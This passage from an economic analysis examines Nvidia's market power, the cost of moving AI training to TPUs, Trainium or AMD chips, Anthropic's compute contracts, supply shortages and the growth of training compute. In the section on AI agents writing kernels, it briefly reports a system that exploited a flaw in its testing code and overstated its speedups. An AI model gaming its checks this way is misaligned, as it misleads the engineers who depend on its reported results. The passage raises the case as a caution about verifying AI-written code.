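The yearly cost of supporting a second vendor's chips includes the initial software rewrite, spread over the years the developer expects to use it, and the work of keeping the two versions of the software consistent. Dividing that cost by the amount saved per dollar of spending gives the break-even level of yearly spending. The numbers in the next table are illustrative, not estimates of any company's costs.

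| Case | Saving | Yearly cost | Spending needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | 25% | $500 million | $2 billion |
| Same developer, but the new software is 15% less efficient | 12% | $500 million | $4.25 billion |
| Small team making a simpler move | 25% | $20 million | $80 million |

The second row shows how sensitive the result is to software. Suppose the new chips cost 25% less for the same rated speed, but the developer's code gets 15% less of that speed than it did on Nvidia's. Each useful calculation then costs 0.75 ÷ 0.85, or about 88% of the old price, so the saving is about 12% instead of 25%. If the code were 25% less efficient, there would be no saving.

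A saving of 25% is plausible for some work. SemiAnalysis found that Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300, so the same output costs up to a third less. But SemiAnalysis measured inference, and Nvidia has since begun shipping Vera Rubin.

The largest developers spend far more than $2 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, according to Epoch AI. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $39 billion a year. These totals include electricity, buildings and computing for users, so they overstate spending on chips for training. Even so, on the illustrative figures, Anthropic would need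 to move just over 5% of its spending to cover the cost.

The rule leaves out delay, which could easily cost more than the engineering. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion. At that rate, a porting problem that reduced a year's sales by 1% would cost it $680 million. The rule also leaves out an important benefit in a shortage. A developer that can use TPUs or Trainium can buy capacity when Nvidia has none to sell, even if that capacity isn't cheaper.

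### Which developers have done it?

In *Introducing Gemini* and later technical reports, Google describes training its Gemini models on TPUs. Apple also trained the larger of its 2024 language models on 8,192 TPUs, though this was well short of a frontier run. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reports that by late 2025, the companies behind two of the leading models, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, used TPUs and Trainium for most of their training and inference infrastructure. This is strong evidence that a developer can reach the frontier without CUDA.

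Google is a special case, because it designed its chips and software together over a decade. Anthropic is the better test of lock-in, since it had to adopt other companies' chips. The next table lists Anthropic's largest known contracts, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Sean, Forlini, 2026), *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026), and *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

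| Supplier | Main chips | Size | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, current contract | TPU | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Google, later capacity | TPU | $125 billion to $150 billion | Starting 2028 to 2031 |
| Lease partly financed by Broadcom | TPU | $125.2 billion | Five years |
| Amazon | Trainium | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | To 2029 |
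| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |
| AMD | AMD | Up to 2 gigawatts | Agreed in July 2026 |

Excluding Google's later capacity, Anthropic's TPU and Trainium contracts total about $357 billion, more than twice the $165 billion for Nvidia's chips. The comparison is rough because cloud contracts cover more than accelerators, and the listed deals account for less than 60% of the $895.4 billion Anthropic had committed by early November. But a company whose software depended on Nvidia could hardly have signed the TPU and Trainium contracts.

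Anthropic already uses other vendors' chips in very large numbers. When it announced its deal with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of capacity, Anthropic wrote that it trained and ran Claude on more than a million Trainium2 chips. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic had also committed by November 2025 to over a million TPUs, mainly for training, buying about 400,000 directly and renting the rest from Google.

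Anthropic also had an unusual advantage with Trainium, because it was closely involved in designing the chip. SemiAnalysis' *Amazon's AI Resurgence* reports this involvement and describes Trainium2 as "converging toward an Anthropic custom-silicon program". Training on a chip is easier for a developer that can ask for changes to it.

Google's other outside customers include Meta, which has agreed to rent large numbers of TPUs, and Safe Superintelligence, the start-up led by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The market for TPUs may be small. TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on Google's TPU going external* (2025), a summary of an interview with SemiAnalysis's founder, puts the number of potential customers with the necessary skills at about ten. That would be enough to reduce Nvidia's sales, because a few developers buy much of the world's computing, but most companies that train models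 would not benefit.

Under agreements with AMD, OpenAI and Meta each plan to deploy up to six gigawatts of its GPUs, and Anthropic plans to deploy two. However, no leading developer is publicly known to have trained a flagship model mainly on AMD's chips. The clearest public example of training entirely on AMD hardware is ZAYA1, a much smaller model with 8.3 billion weights that the start-up Zyphra trained in 2025. The large contracts show that developers expect AMD's software to be good enough, but they may intend to use many of the chips for inference.

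OpenAI is designing its own accelerator, and Broadcom is helping develop it and supplying the networking. In October 2025 the companies announced plans to deploy ten gigawatts of the chips, with the first racks due in the second half of 2026 and the last by the end of 2029. Reuters reported in early 2025 that OpenAI would at first use its chip mainly to run models. That would free Nvidia GPUs for training, but OpenAI's training software would still be tied to those GPUs.

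In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had failed to complete a successful training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. Huawei's chips and software were less mature than Google's, and DeepSeek probably didn't lack talent, since its programmers are known for their skill with Nvidia's hardware.

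There is much less evidence about smaller developers. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examines the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's site for signs of the hardware used to train them, and finds that developers seldom disclose it. Failed attempts to leave Nvidia are even less likely to become public, so the known cases probably make switching look easier than it is.

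### The cost of variety

Supporting several kinds of chips is a permanent expense. Anthropic has built software that assigns work to Trainium, TPUs, or GPUs from Nvidia or AMD, and its prospectus describes this as the product of "years of significant investment", Forlini reports. Anthropic (2026) says this lets it match each job to the most suitable chips and makes it more resilient if one supplier has problems.

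Anthropic has also had trouble keeping the systems consistent. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse, and Anthropic traced the complaints to three overlapping faults (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025).

One fault sent some requests to servers set up for a different context length, the amount of text a model can consider at once. At its worst, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The fault was in the routing, not in any chip.

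The other two faults occurred on TPUs. In one, a wrong setting on some servers corrupted the choice of words, so a model might put Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. This fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for four days and Sonnet 4 for just over a week.

The last fault was a bug in the XLA compiler. When a model produces text, it scores every possible next token, and the software then picks the highest-scoring ones. Anthropic used an approximate method for this step to save time, and the bug sometimes made it return the wrong tokens. As a result, Claude Haiku 3.5 gave worse answers for almost two weeks. The bug was hard to find because the error appeared only under certain conditions.

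Anthropic wrote that each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports confusing. Philipp Schmid, an engineer at its competitor Google DeepMind, raised the fair question of whether the flexibility of using several platforms was worth the effect on development speed and customers.

All three faults affected inference, so they aren't direct evidence about training. A similar compiler error in training could do more lasting damage, because it might alter the weights themselves. Even after these problems, Anthropic signed much larger contracts for TPUs and Trainium over the following year, so it evidently judged that using a variety of chips was worth the trouble.

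### Can AI agents do the porting?

Writing kernels suits AI agents because a computer can check whether a new kernel gives the same output as the old one and runs faster. In early 2025, Anne Ouyang and colleagues at Stanford introduced KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks, and found that the best models matched PyTorch's speed in fewer than 20% of them. In February 2026, researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported that their CUDA Agent had beaten PyTorch's compiler on all the tasks in KernelBench's two easier levels and 92% of those in the hardest.

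KernelBench normally measures speed on Nvidia's GPUs, so these results could strengthen Nvidia's position by improving its software too. Meta's KernelEvolve, an agent described in December 2025, is more relevant to switching vendors because it writes kernels for Nvidia's GPUs, AMD's GPUs and Meta's in-house MTIA chips. It produced correct versions of 160 basic PyTorch operations on all three, and Meta reported that work that had taken weeks now took hours. Meta built it mainly for the models that choose advertisements and posts, which are quite different from a frontier language model.

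Agents can also handle a chip they have not seen before. Anthropic used to give job applicants a test in which they optimised a program for a simulated accelerator. In January 2026 its engineer Tristan Hume wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 had matched the best applicants within the time allowed. The model could not succeed just by copying familiar CUDA programs, because the simulated chip had no large body of public code.

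Speeding up a kernel speeds up the whole training run by a smaller percentage. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, sped up one important Gemini kernel by 23%, which shortened training by 1%. That saving is valuable on a frontier budget, but the main benefit of such agents to a lab switching chips is that engineers no longer spend months on each kernel.

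Checking AI-written code remains the hard part. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer could speed up some operations by 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers soon found that the system had exploited a flaw in the testing code, and that at least one kernel reported as much faster was slower. Sakana acknowledged the mistake. A developer moving a training run to another vendor's chips would need stronger tests, including tests on thousands of chips at once, where many faults first appear.

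Agents therefore reduce the lock-in that comes from having to rewrite code, probably by more in late 2026 than these tests showed, because models have kept improving. They help less with network design, long trial runs or contracts. Suppose, again for illustration, that kernels make up half of the $500 million yearly cost and agents do that work for a fifth of the price. The total falls to $300 million, and the break-even spending falls from $2 billion to $1.2 billion. Switching would then be worthwhile for more companies, but still not for a small laboratory.

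### Does a credible alternative lower Nvidia's price?

In theory, a customer can benefit from rival chips without using them, because Nvidia has a reason to offer better terms to a customer it believes could switch. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had already saved about 30% on its Nvidia fleet by credibly threatening to use TPUs or other chips, according to The Decoder's *The mere existence of Google TPUs reportedly saved OpenAI 30%*.

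The claimed 30% saving may not have been a price cut, although The Decoder calls it a negotiated discount. TBPN Digest ties the saving to an equity stake, but it describes OpenAI as a shareholder in Nvidia rather than the reverse. Based on Huang's revenue estimates for Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the $10 billion per gigawatt that Nvidia then planned to invest in OpenAI would have equaled 25% to 40% of the equipment's price, a range that includes the claimed 30%.

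The smaller investment that Nvidia made in February 2026 was worth only about 15% of the price of Vera Rubin systems on the same basis, and Nvidia received shares in return. If those shares were worth what Nvidia paid, OpenAI got funding on ordinary terms and no discount. The 30% figure is best read as an estimate of the support OpenAI expected in late 2025, not evidence that Nvidia charged OpenAI 30% less.

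Nvidia's accounts show no sign of a general price cut. It reported a gross margin of 73.4% in the quarter to October 2025 and 74.8% a year later, even though Google had begun selling TPUs to outsiders. With a starting margin of 75% and unchanged costs, a 30% cut to all prices would have lowered the margin to about 64%. A private discount of the same size for a customer that accounted for a tenth of sales would be much harder to see, because it would lower the margin by less than one percentage point.

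The discount that hyperscalers get on Nvidia's switches, because they can design their networks without them, is better evidence that alternatives matter. The same bargaining should work for accelerators, but it is weaker during a shortage, when Nvidia can sell a departing customer's chips to someone else. A threat to use TPUs probably has more effect on agreements for later years, when Nvidia is less sure of selling everything it makes.

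If Nvidia lowers its price enough to keep a customer that threatens to switch, switching no longer saves much. But the customer still has to pay to maintain working software for other vendors' chips, or Nvidia will stop believing the threat. Developers that can't afford to maintain that software would benefit only if Nvidia lowered its prices for everyone.

### Groq and Hugging Face

Nvidia has also spent heavily on companies that could have made it easier to use other chips. One was Groq, whose technology it licensed in December 2025. As part of the deal, Nvidia hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, who had helped create Google's first TPU. Groq's chip stores weights in fast memory on the processor instead of in high-bandwidth memory. This lets it produce text quickly, but each chip has very little of this memory, which makes it a poor choice for frontier training.

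The deal therefore took no training chip off the market. Customers may have lost a future supplier, though, because Groq might have gone on to build training chips if it had succeeded in inference. The licence is non-exclusive and Groq still exists, so another company could license the same designs, but it would have to develop them without most of the people who know them best.

Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face concerns software more directly. More than 18 million people use Hugging Face's website to share over 3 million models, according to Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. The company also maintains Transformers, a popular library for running and training models, and separate packages that help models run on TPUs, Trainium and AMD's GPUs. If the deal goes through, Nvidia will own some of the tools that its customers use to switch to other vendors' chips.

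Huang promised in a blog post that Hugging Face would keep supporting other companies' chips and would not require anyone to use Nvidia's. Nvidia could keep that promise and still make its own chips work better on the site, such as by adding new features for them first. There is no evidence that it plans to do this, but Huang has since resigned, and regulators may reasonably want a firmer commitment. Frontier developers face little risk because they write most of their own training software. The risk is greater for small companies and universities that need Hugging Face's libraries to try another chip.

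### Buying chips from a competitor

The main alternatives to Nvidia's chips come from Google and Amazon, which also develop AI models and so can compete with their customers. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers might "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that could help them compete, Forlini reports. Nvidia publishes models too, but it earns its money from chips and has no chatbot business on the scale of Google's.

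So far, Google has been willing to supply its rivals. It will sell more than 20% of all TPUs shipped between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 directly to Anthropic, according to SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking*. Google has promised Anthropic many more through its cloud. SemiAnalysis contrasts these long contracts with those of Meta and SpaceX, which rent out spare capacity on terms that let them take it back for their own researchers. Google can't easily do that, so in a shortage its sales to Anthropic may leave Google DeepMind with fewer chips.

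Google has good commercial reasons to supply Anthropic with TPUs. It earns revenue from the chips, owns part of Anthropic and can spread the cost of developing TPUs over more units. Those reasons could weaken if Claude took too many customers from Gemini. Google would find it hard to withdraw from its existing contracts, but it could refuse to renew them or make outsiders wait longer for its newest chips.

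Anthropic is also tied to these suppliers by contract. It must make minimum payments to Google and Amazon whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, according to Sean. If Nvidia or AMD released a much better training chip in 2028, Anthropic's software might be ready for it, but much of its budget would already be committed elsewhere.

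Anthropic hopes to depend less on its competitors by leasing TPUs for data centres it controls, under a programme called Anthropic Direct. This gives it more say over how the machines are used, but Google still designs the chips with Broadcom. Broadcom may lend Anthropic up to $42 billion for the lease, and Dina reports that Anthropic warned investors of "potential conflicts of interest" because Broadcom would both set hardware prices and provide the loan.

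## Does concentration slow the growth of training compute?

In 2026 shortages of memory, packaging and electricity limit output whoever designs the chips, so Nvidia's margin mostly affects who gets computing power and who profits from it. Higher prices still set back a developer with a fixed budget, by about three months of growth on illustrative figures. Critics of Nvidia's position argue that the world's stock of AI computing power, which roughly tripled in 2025, would have grown faster in a competitive market, because a dominant seller can earn more by making fewer chips and charging more for each. That argument applies when factories have spare capacity, so concentration could do more to slow total growth later in the decade, if factories catch up and money becomes the main limit.

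### When a monopolist makes fewer chips

Suppose demand for accelerators follows P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of chips sold, and each chip costs 20 to make. If many vendors compete, they undercut one another until the price falls to 20, and customers buy 80 chips.

A monopolist has to cut its price on every chip to sell one more. If each chip costs 20 to make and Q chips sell at a price of P = 100 − Q, its profit is (P − 20) × Q, or (80 − Q) × Q. This is highest when Q is 40 and the price is 60. Customers willing to pay more than the 20 a chip costs to make, but less than 60, go without.

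Output falls again if the chips reach developers through a cloud company that is also a monopolist. If the cloud company buys chips at a wholesale price W and has no other costs, it faces the same trade-off as the chip vendor and buys (100 − W) ÷ 2 chips. The vendor's profit, (W − 20) × (100 − W) ÷ 2, is then highest at a wholesale price of 60, so the cloud company buys only 20 chips and charges 80 for each. Spengler showed in 1950, as Akimitsu recounts, that a chain of monopolies produces less and charges more than one firm that owns every stage, an effect called double marginalisation. The sellers also lose, since the two companies here earn 1,200 between them and a merged company would earn 1,600.

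Now suppose a shortage of memory means that nobody can make more than 30 chips.

| Sellers | Output and price with ample capacity | Output and price with capacity for 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Competing vendors and clouds | 80 at a price of 20 | 30 at a price of 70 |
| Chip monopolist, competing clouds | 40 at a price of 60 | 30 at a price of 70 |
| Chip monopolist, monopoly cloud | 20 at a price of 80 | 20 at a price of 80 |

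With competing clouds, the monopolist would like to sell 40 chips but can make only 30, so it supplies as many as competing vendors would. The profit of 50 on each chip is scarcity rent, which customers would also pay in a competitive market. It is 71% of the price, close to Nvidia's actual margin. Competition among chip designers would change only who receives the rent, because rival designers would bid against one another for memory until most of the 50 went to the memory makers.

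As the bottom row shows, a seller that holds back output leaves spare capacity somewhere, which helps tell the cases apart. A monopoly cloud would buy only 20 chips and leave a third of the factories' capacity idle. If factories could make 50 chips, a monopolist selling through competing clouds would stop at 40. In 2026, spare capacity is hard to find.

The cloud market is also too competitive for the extreme version of double marginalisation. It is about as concentrated as a market of seven equal firms. In a standard model where each cloud company chooses how many chips to buy, seven companies would want to buy 35 chips in total, which is more than the 30 available, while a single company would want only 20. Nvidia also takes a share of some neoclouds' rental revenue, which could shrink the problem further, since a vendor that earns from rentals has less reason to charge a high price for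 the chips.

In this model, even with ample capacity, a monopoly reduces the computing power supplied at any given time but does not slow its growth. If the 100 in the demand equation grows each year, the monopolist always supplies half as much as competing vendors would, so both amounts grow at the same rate. If output triples every year, the monopolized market is between seven and eight months behind the competitive one.

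### Memory, packaging and power

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. To get these shares, it multiplied each company's estimated chip output by the amount of each input a chip uses, then divided by world supply. It also adjusted for timing, because TSMC makes the logic about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before shipping. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so the packaging estimate relies on industry analysts' figures.

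Epoch AI compares the use of CoWoS packaging with capacity, so a share above 90% means that TSMC had little to spare. For high-bandwidth memory, it compares the four companies' use with the size of the market in dollars, which shows who bought the memory but not whether the makers could have produced more. Hardly anyone except AI chip designers buys either product, so those designers would use most of the supply even if it were plentiful. Memory makers' full order books and rising prices are better evidence of a memory shortage.

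Packaging was the tightest constraint on accelerator supply in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI. TSMC then quickly expanded its packaging capacity, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, and the four designers' share of its CoWoS output fell to 80–85%. Memory became the bottleneck during 2025, and Epoch AI expected in May 2026 that the shortage would last through 2027. American export controls had closed off China, previously a large buyer, but the American designers' demand grew fast enough to use up nearly all the supply.

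Advanced logic could be the next constraint, because new chips such as Nvidia's Rubin use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which phone makers and others also want. This constraint is weaker because AI chip designers' high profit margins let them outbid those customers for wafers. The two logic dies in a B200 cost about $1,100, counting those lost in faulty packages. If TSMC doubled its wafer price, the chip's cost would rise by less than 4% of its usual selling price.

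Output of computing power can still grow faster than that of materials. TSMC's year-end figures imply that its average packaging capacity roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025, while newly installed computing capacity grew 2.7-fold, according to Epoch AI. The difference suggests that designers got about 30% more computing power out of each packaged wafer, though the two figures cover slightly different sets of chips.

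Electricity is a separate limit on the growth of training compute. Epoch AI notes that an AI data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. Shilov reports that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in the October quarter. If the rest of Nvidia's data-centre revenue came from Blackwell, Huang's figures for revenue per gigawatt imply that the quarter's sales would need at least 4 gigawatts of new capacity, or 16 gigawatts a year at that rate. By comparison, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025.

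VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 analyst call lists power, financing, memory and chip manufacturing as constraints at a time when cloud providers were sold out. A year later, power is clearly delaying some customers, since Nvidia may serve another buyer first when a data centre isn't ready. But if power were the main limit on the whole market, Nvidia would have unsold chips, whereas in August it expected to turn away orders for lack of supply. Memory therefore looks like the tighter constraint on the market as a whole, while power affects which buyers can use their chips on time.

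Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that hyperscalers had quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, and that demand for tokens still seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Using more chips to serve users leaves fewer for training, unless developers pay for both.

### Is Nvidia holding capacity back?

The limit of 30 chips is fixed in the model, but Nvidia helps decide how much capacity its suppliers build. A dominant vendor could reserve too little memory and packaging, then blame the resulting shortage for its high prices.

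Nvidia's recent purchases don't fit that description. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion by October. Nvidia's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* attributes the rise to July mainly to memory. About $203 billion of the October total falls in the financial year to January 2028, according to Scott (2026), in *Nvidia's (NASDAQ*. That is 1.7 times Nvidia's annualized direct costs in the October quarter. Some of the increase reflects higher memory prices, so the number of chips will grow by less than spending. If memory made up 63% of costs and its price rose by a fifth, for example, the same spending would pay for about 54% more chips.

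A high margin gives a vendor a good reason to order generously. Suppose Nvidia must order materials before it knows what demand will be and can't use the leftovers. Ordering enough for one more chip is worthwhile as long as

chance that a customer wants the chip × price > cost

so Nvidia should keep ordering until the chance of running short is down to cost ÷ price, which is one minus the gross margin. At a margin of 75%, it should accept a shortage about one year in four. At AMD's 49%, a vendor would accept one about every other year. In practice, Nvidia could use much of the leftover memory later, which makes a large order safer still.

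The rule assumes a fixed price, but a monopolist might worry that selling more chips would force its prices down. That worry should be weak while Nvidia sells below the market-clearing price. The rule also assumes that Nvidia loses the sale when it runs short. If customers wait because they have nowhere else to go, a shortage costs Nvidia less, and it can order more cautiously than a vendor with close rivals. This may have been true in earlier years, when Nvidia's customers had fewer alternatives, and some of today's shortage may result from orders Nvidia didn't place then, but there is no good public evidence on this.

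#### Do the commitments create capacity or take it from rivals?

Nvidia describes its commitments as a way to expand supply, and several of its contracts pay for new production. In November, Nvidia announced that Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of the substrates that packaged chips sit on, would expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its present level. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, with the full expansion due in the third quarter of 2028. Other agreements cover packaging, testing and optical parts. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, reports that the added supply will arrive from 2027 through 2028.

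Long contracts make it safer for suppliers to build, because customers can take on the risk that demand will fall. This matters for memory factories, which cost billions of dollars and take years to complete. Micron had signed $100 billion of supply agreements by June 2026, backed by about $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit from its customers, according to S&P Global (2026). The contracts are take-or-pay, so a customer owes the money even if it no longer wants the memory.

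But the same contracts can take capacity away from other buyers. The new Kinsus capacity is for Nvidia alone. *NVIDIA Secures SK Hynix HBM Memory In $500B AI Infrastructure Deal* (Lilly, 2026) describes a long-term agreement for the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, which AMD and Google also need for their chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's share of the world's high-bandwidth memory had already grown from roughly 45% in early 2024 to over 75% in late 2025.

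The delivery date is the best guide to whether an order mainly adds memory capacity or mainly secures supply ahead of other buyers. Suppliers can't open many new memory factories before 2028, so an order for 2027 mostly determines who gets the output of existing production lines. An order for 2029 can lead a supplier to build a line it otherwise wouldn't. Just over half of Nvidia's commitments fall in the year to January 2028, so much of that money is probably securing supply ahead of other buyers. The later commitments are more likely to add capacity.

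Some of the buyers who lose out don't make AI chips. Scott points out that high-bandwidth memory uses the same wafers as the ordinary memory in phones and computers. When Nvidia outbids the companies that make those devices, the world gets more AI computing power and fewer phones and computers. Apple's gross margin fell by 2.2 percentage points in a single quarter, and its finance chief said that, after adjusting for tariff refunds, memory accounted for more than the whole decline. HP sold 16% fewer computers in its most recent quarter.

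If Nvidia takes memory from Google or AMD, the total computing power produced changes only to the extent that one company's chips do more computing per gigabyte than another's. The serious danger would be Nvidia reserving memory and then not using it. The Wall Street Journal's report that Nvidia expected more wafers and memory than it needed suggests this is possible. Nvidia would have a strong financial reason to resell the surplus or to sell more chips at lower prices, but it could also hold the memory for later products while its competitors didn't have enough.

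### What the margin costs one buyer

Lower chip prices would let a developer buy more computing power with the same budget. Suppose the vendor's equipment makes up 60% of a cluster's cost, and the vendor's gross margin falls from 75% to 50%. Of each $100 the developer now spends, $60 goes to the vendor, whose direct cost is $15. At a 50% margin, the vendor would charge $30 for the same equipment, reducing the total from $100 to $70. The original budget would then buy 1.43 times as much computing power (100 ÷ 70).

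This gain can be expressed as time. If a developer's computing power grows fourfold a year, the time it takes to grow by a factor of 1.43 is

ln 1.43 ÷ ln 4 = 0.26 years

or about three months. The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

| Vendor's share of the developer's cost | Change in margin | Compute for the same budget | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% to 50% | 1.43 times | 3.1 months |
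| 50% | 75% to 50% | 1.33 times | 2.5 months |
| 60% | 75% to zero | 1.82 times | 5.2 months |
| 29%, renting at $2 an hour | 75% to 50% | 1.17 times | 1.4 months |

The last row covers the earlier example of a developer that rents H100s, assuming the cloud company passes on the whole saving. Cloud companies would have little reason to do that in a shortage, so a developer that rents might gain nothing. The same saving is worth more time when compute grows more slowly. If compute grows threefold a year, a factor of 1.43 is worth almost four months.

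The developer gains these months only once. With the lower margin, it has 1.43 times as much computing power both this year and next, so its capacity grows fourfold with either margin. For growth to speed up, the vendor would have to keep lowering its margin. A fall from 75% to 50% spread over three years would raise annual growth from fourfold to about 4.5-fold, and growth would return to fourfold when the margin stopped falling. Some of the gain might compound if the developer used its extra computing power to earn more revenue and then bought more chips, but that would depend on customers and competitors as well as chip prices.

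When supply is fixed, the calculation also holds only for a single buyer, not for the whole market. In the model with capacity for 30 chips, suppose the vendor cuts its price from 70 to 50. Customers want 50 chips, but the factories still make 30. A developer that gets a private discount can buy more only because someone else buys less. If every developer gets the discount, they all have more money to compete for the same chips, so either rents rise or the queue gets longer.

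A general price cut could add to supply indirectly if developers spent the savings on power stations or prepaid memory contracts. But the new capacity would take years to arrive, and Nvidia already spends some of its own profit in the same way.

### How fast is training compute growing?

OpenAI's computing capacity has been growing faster than the world's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly quadrupling each year. Its electrical capacity tripled annually over the same period, and better chips accounted for the rest of the growth. The compute used in developers' largest training runs has grown at a similar rate, four- to fivefold a year, although data on the leading companies' runs is scarce after early 2025.

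Anthropic seems to be keeping up. Its spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Spending and capacity can grow at different rates, because rents have been rising and chips improving.

Hyperscalers have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these trends imply that the computing power added worldwide grows about 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3), a little below the 2.7-fold growth of 2025. Epoch AI considers two- to threefold growth a reasonable expectation. The 30% trend is based on the prices customers pay, so it combines technical progress with changes in vendors' margins. If vendors had kept raising their margins, the chips' cost-effectiveness before margins would have improved by more than 30% a year.

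Frontier developers' computing power can grow faster than the world's total because they still use only part of that total. OpenAI accounted for 10% to 15% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimates for the five leading developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but the five developers' share of the chips in operation depends on how quickly customers install them. If installation takes three months, around 16 million were running and the five developers' share was 38%. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and the share was just over half. Epoch AI judges that the five probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, open models, cloud customers and systems such as those that choose advertisements and videos.

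#### When the headroom runs out

This room for growth could disappear within a few years. Epoch AI illustrates the problem with OpenAI and Anthropic, which together used perhaps 20% of the world's AI computing power. If their capacity quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third annually:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

It reaches 40% in about two and a half years and roughly 80% in five. Before it reaches 100%, the two companies will have to slow to the rate at which the industry can make and install chips, unless that rate rises.

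With chips becoming only 30% more cost-effective each year, the world would eventually have to roughly triple its spending every year to keep quadrupling frontier developers' total computing power. From $1 trillion in 2027, spending would have to reach about $3 trillion in 2028 and $9 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI puts $1 trillion at almost 1% of the world's economic output, so spending in 2029 would be around 9%. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the economy dramatically. Otherwise, developers' computing power will grow more slowly, though they would keep adding chips and the chips would keep improving.

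The effect of chip margins on frontier growth depends on whether developers can still take a larger share of the chip supply. While they can, a developer grows mainly by doing so, and its success depends on how much more it can pay than other users. High prices may even help the richest developers by discouraging other buyers. Once developers can no longer increase their share, their growth depends on total chip production. If memory and packaging are still short, margins will have little effect on production. If suppliers have built enough capacity but investors are reluctant to spend more, margins will matter a great deal, because a fall from 75% to 50% would let the same investment pay for 1.43 times as many chips.

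Even in the strongest case for the claim that concentration slows training, a lower margin would have a limited benefit. It could reduce the spending needed in 2028 from $3.1 trillion to about $2.2 trillion, but the world would have to triple its spending again in 2029 to stay on the same path.

### Faster now, slower later?

Cheaper chips may mostly bring growth in training compute forward. A developer spends as much on its largest training system as its investors and revenue allow. Suppose that limit is $150 billion in 2030. If chips were cheaper, the developer would still spend $150 billion but get a more powerful system. If the chip seller's margin were 50% instead of 75%, the $150 billion would buy a system that would cost $214 billion at the higher margin.

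Competition will probably reduce chip vendors' margins eventually as Google, Amazon and others expand. If margins fall in 2027 instead of 2035, developers get the extra computing power eight years sooner but have one less source of growth in the 2030s. Once prices have fallen to vendors' costs, further growth in training compute depends on better chips, cheaper manufacturing and a larger economy. For safety researchers concerned with how quickly AI advances in the next few years, the timing may matter more than the eventual amount of compute.

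Nvidia's defenders can reply that its profits pay for better chips, which would affect the growth rate itself and could matter more than a one-off saving. Suppose chips become 30% more cost-effective each year with a high margin, but would improve by only 25% a year without it. The faster rate would make up for a 1.43-fold loss after about nine years. If the rate without the high margin were 20%, it would take about four and a half years.

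Nvidia's accounts indicate that it doesn't need its present margin to fund research. In the October quarter, it spent $9.2 billion on operating expenses and returned about three times as much, $28.1 billion, to shareholders through dividends and share purchases. Its operating expenses had grown by 57% in a year and its revenue by 103%. If Nvidia had sold the same products at a 50% gross margin, it would have had $58 billion in revenue and $29 billion in gross profit, enough to cover its operating expenses with $20 billion left.

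The stronger argument that high margins speed up chip development is that they give companies a reason to invest, rather than the cash to do it. A company spends more on a new chip if it expects to sell it at a high margin, and Nvidia's profits have encouraged Google, Amazon and OpenAI to design their own chips. But the economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a secure monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because its new product partly replaces sales it would have made anyway. Nvidia doesn't behave like a secure monopolist. It has been releasing major designs every year or two, and its largest customers now have other chips to choose from. The threat of competition may be improving chips more than high margins are, but nobody can observe how fast Nvidia would have improved its chips with lower profits.

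### Google as a comparison

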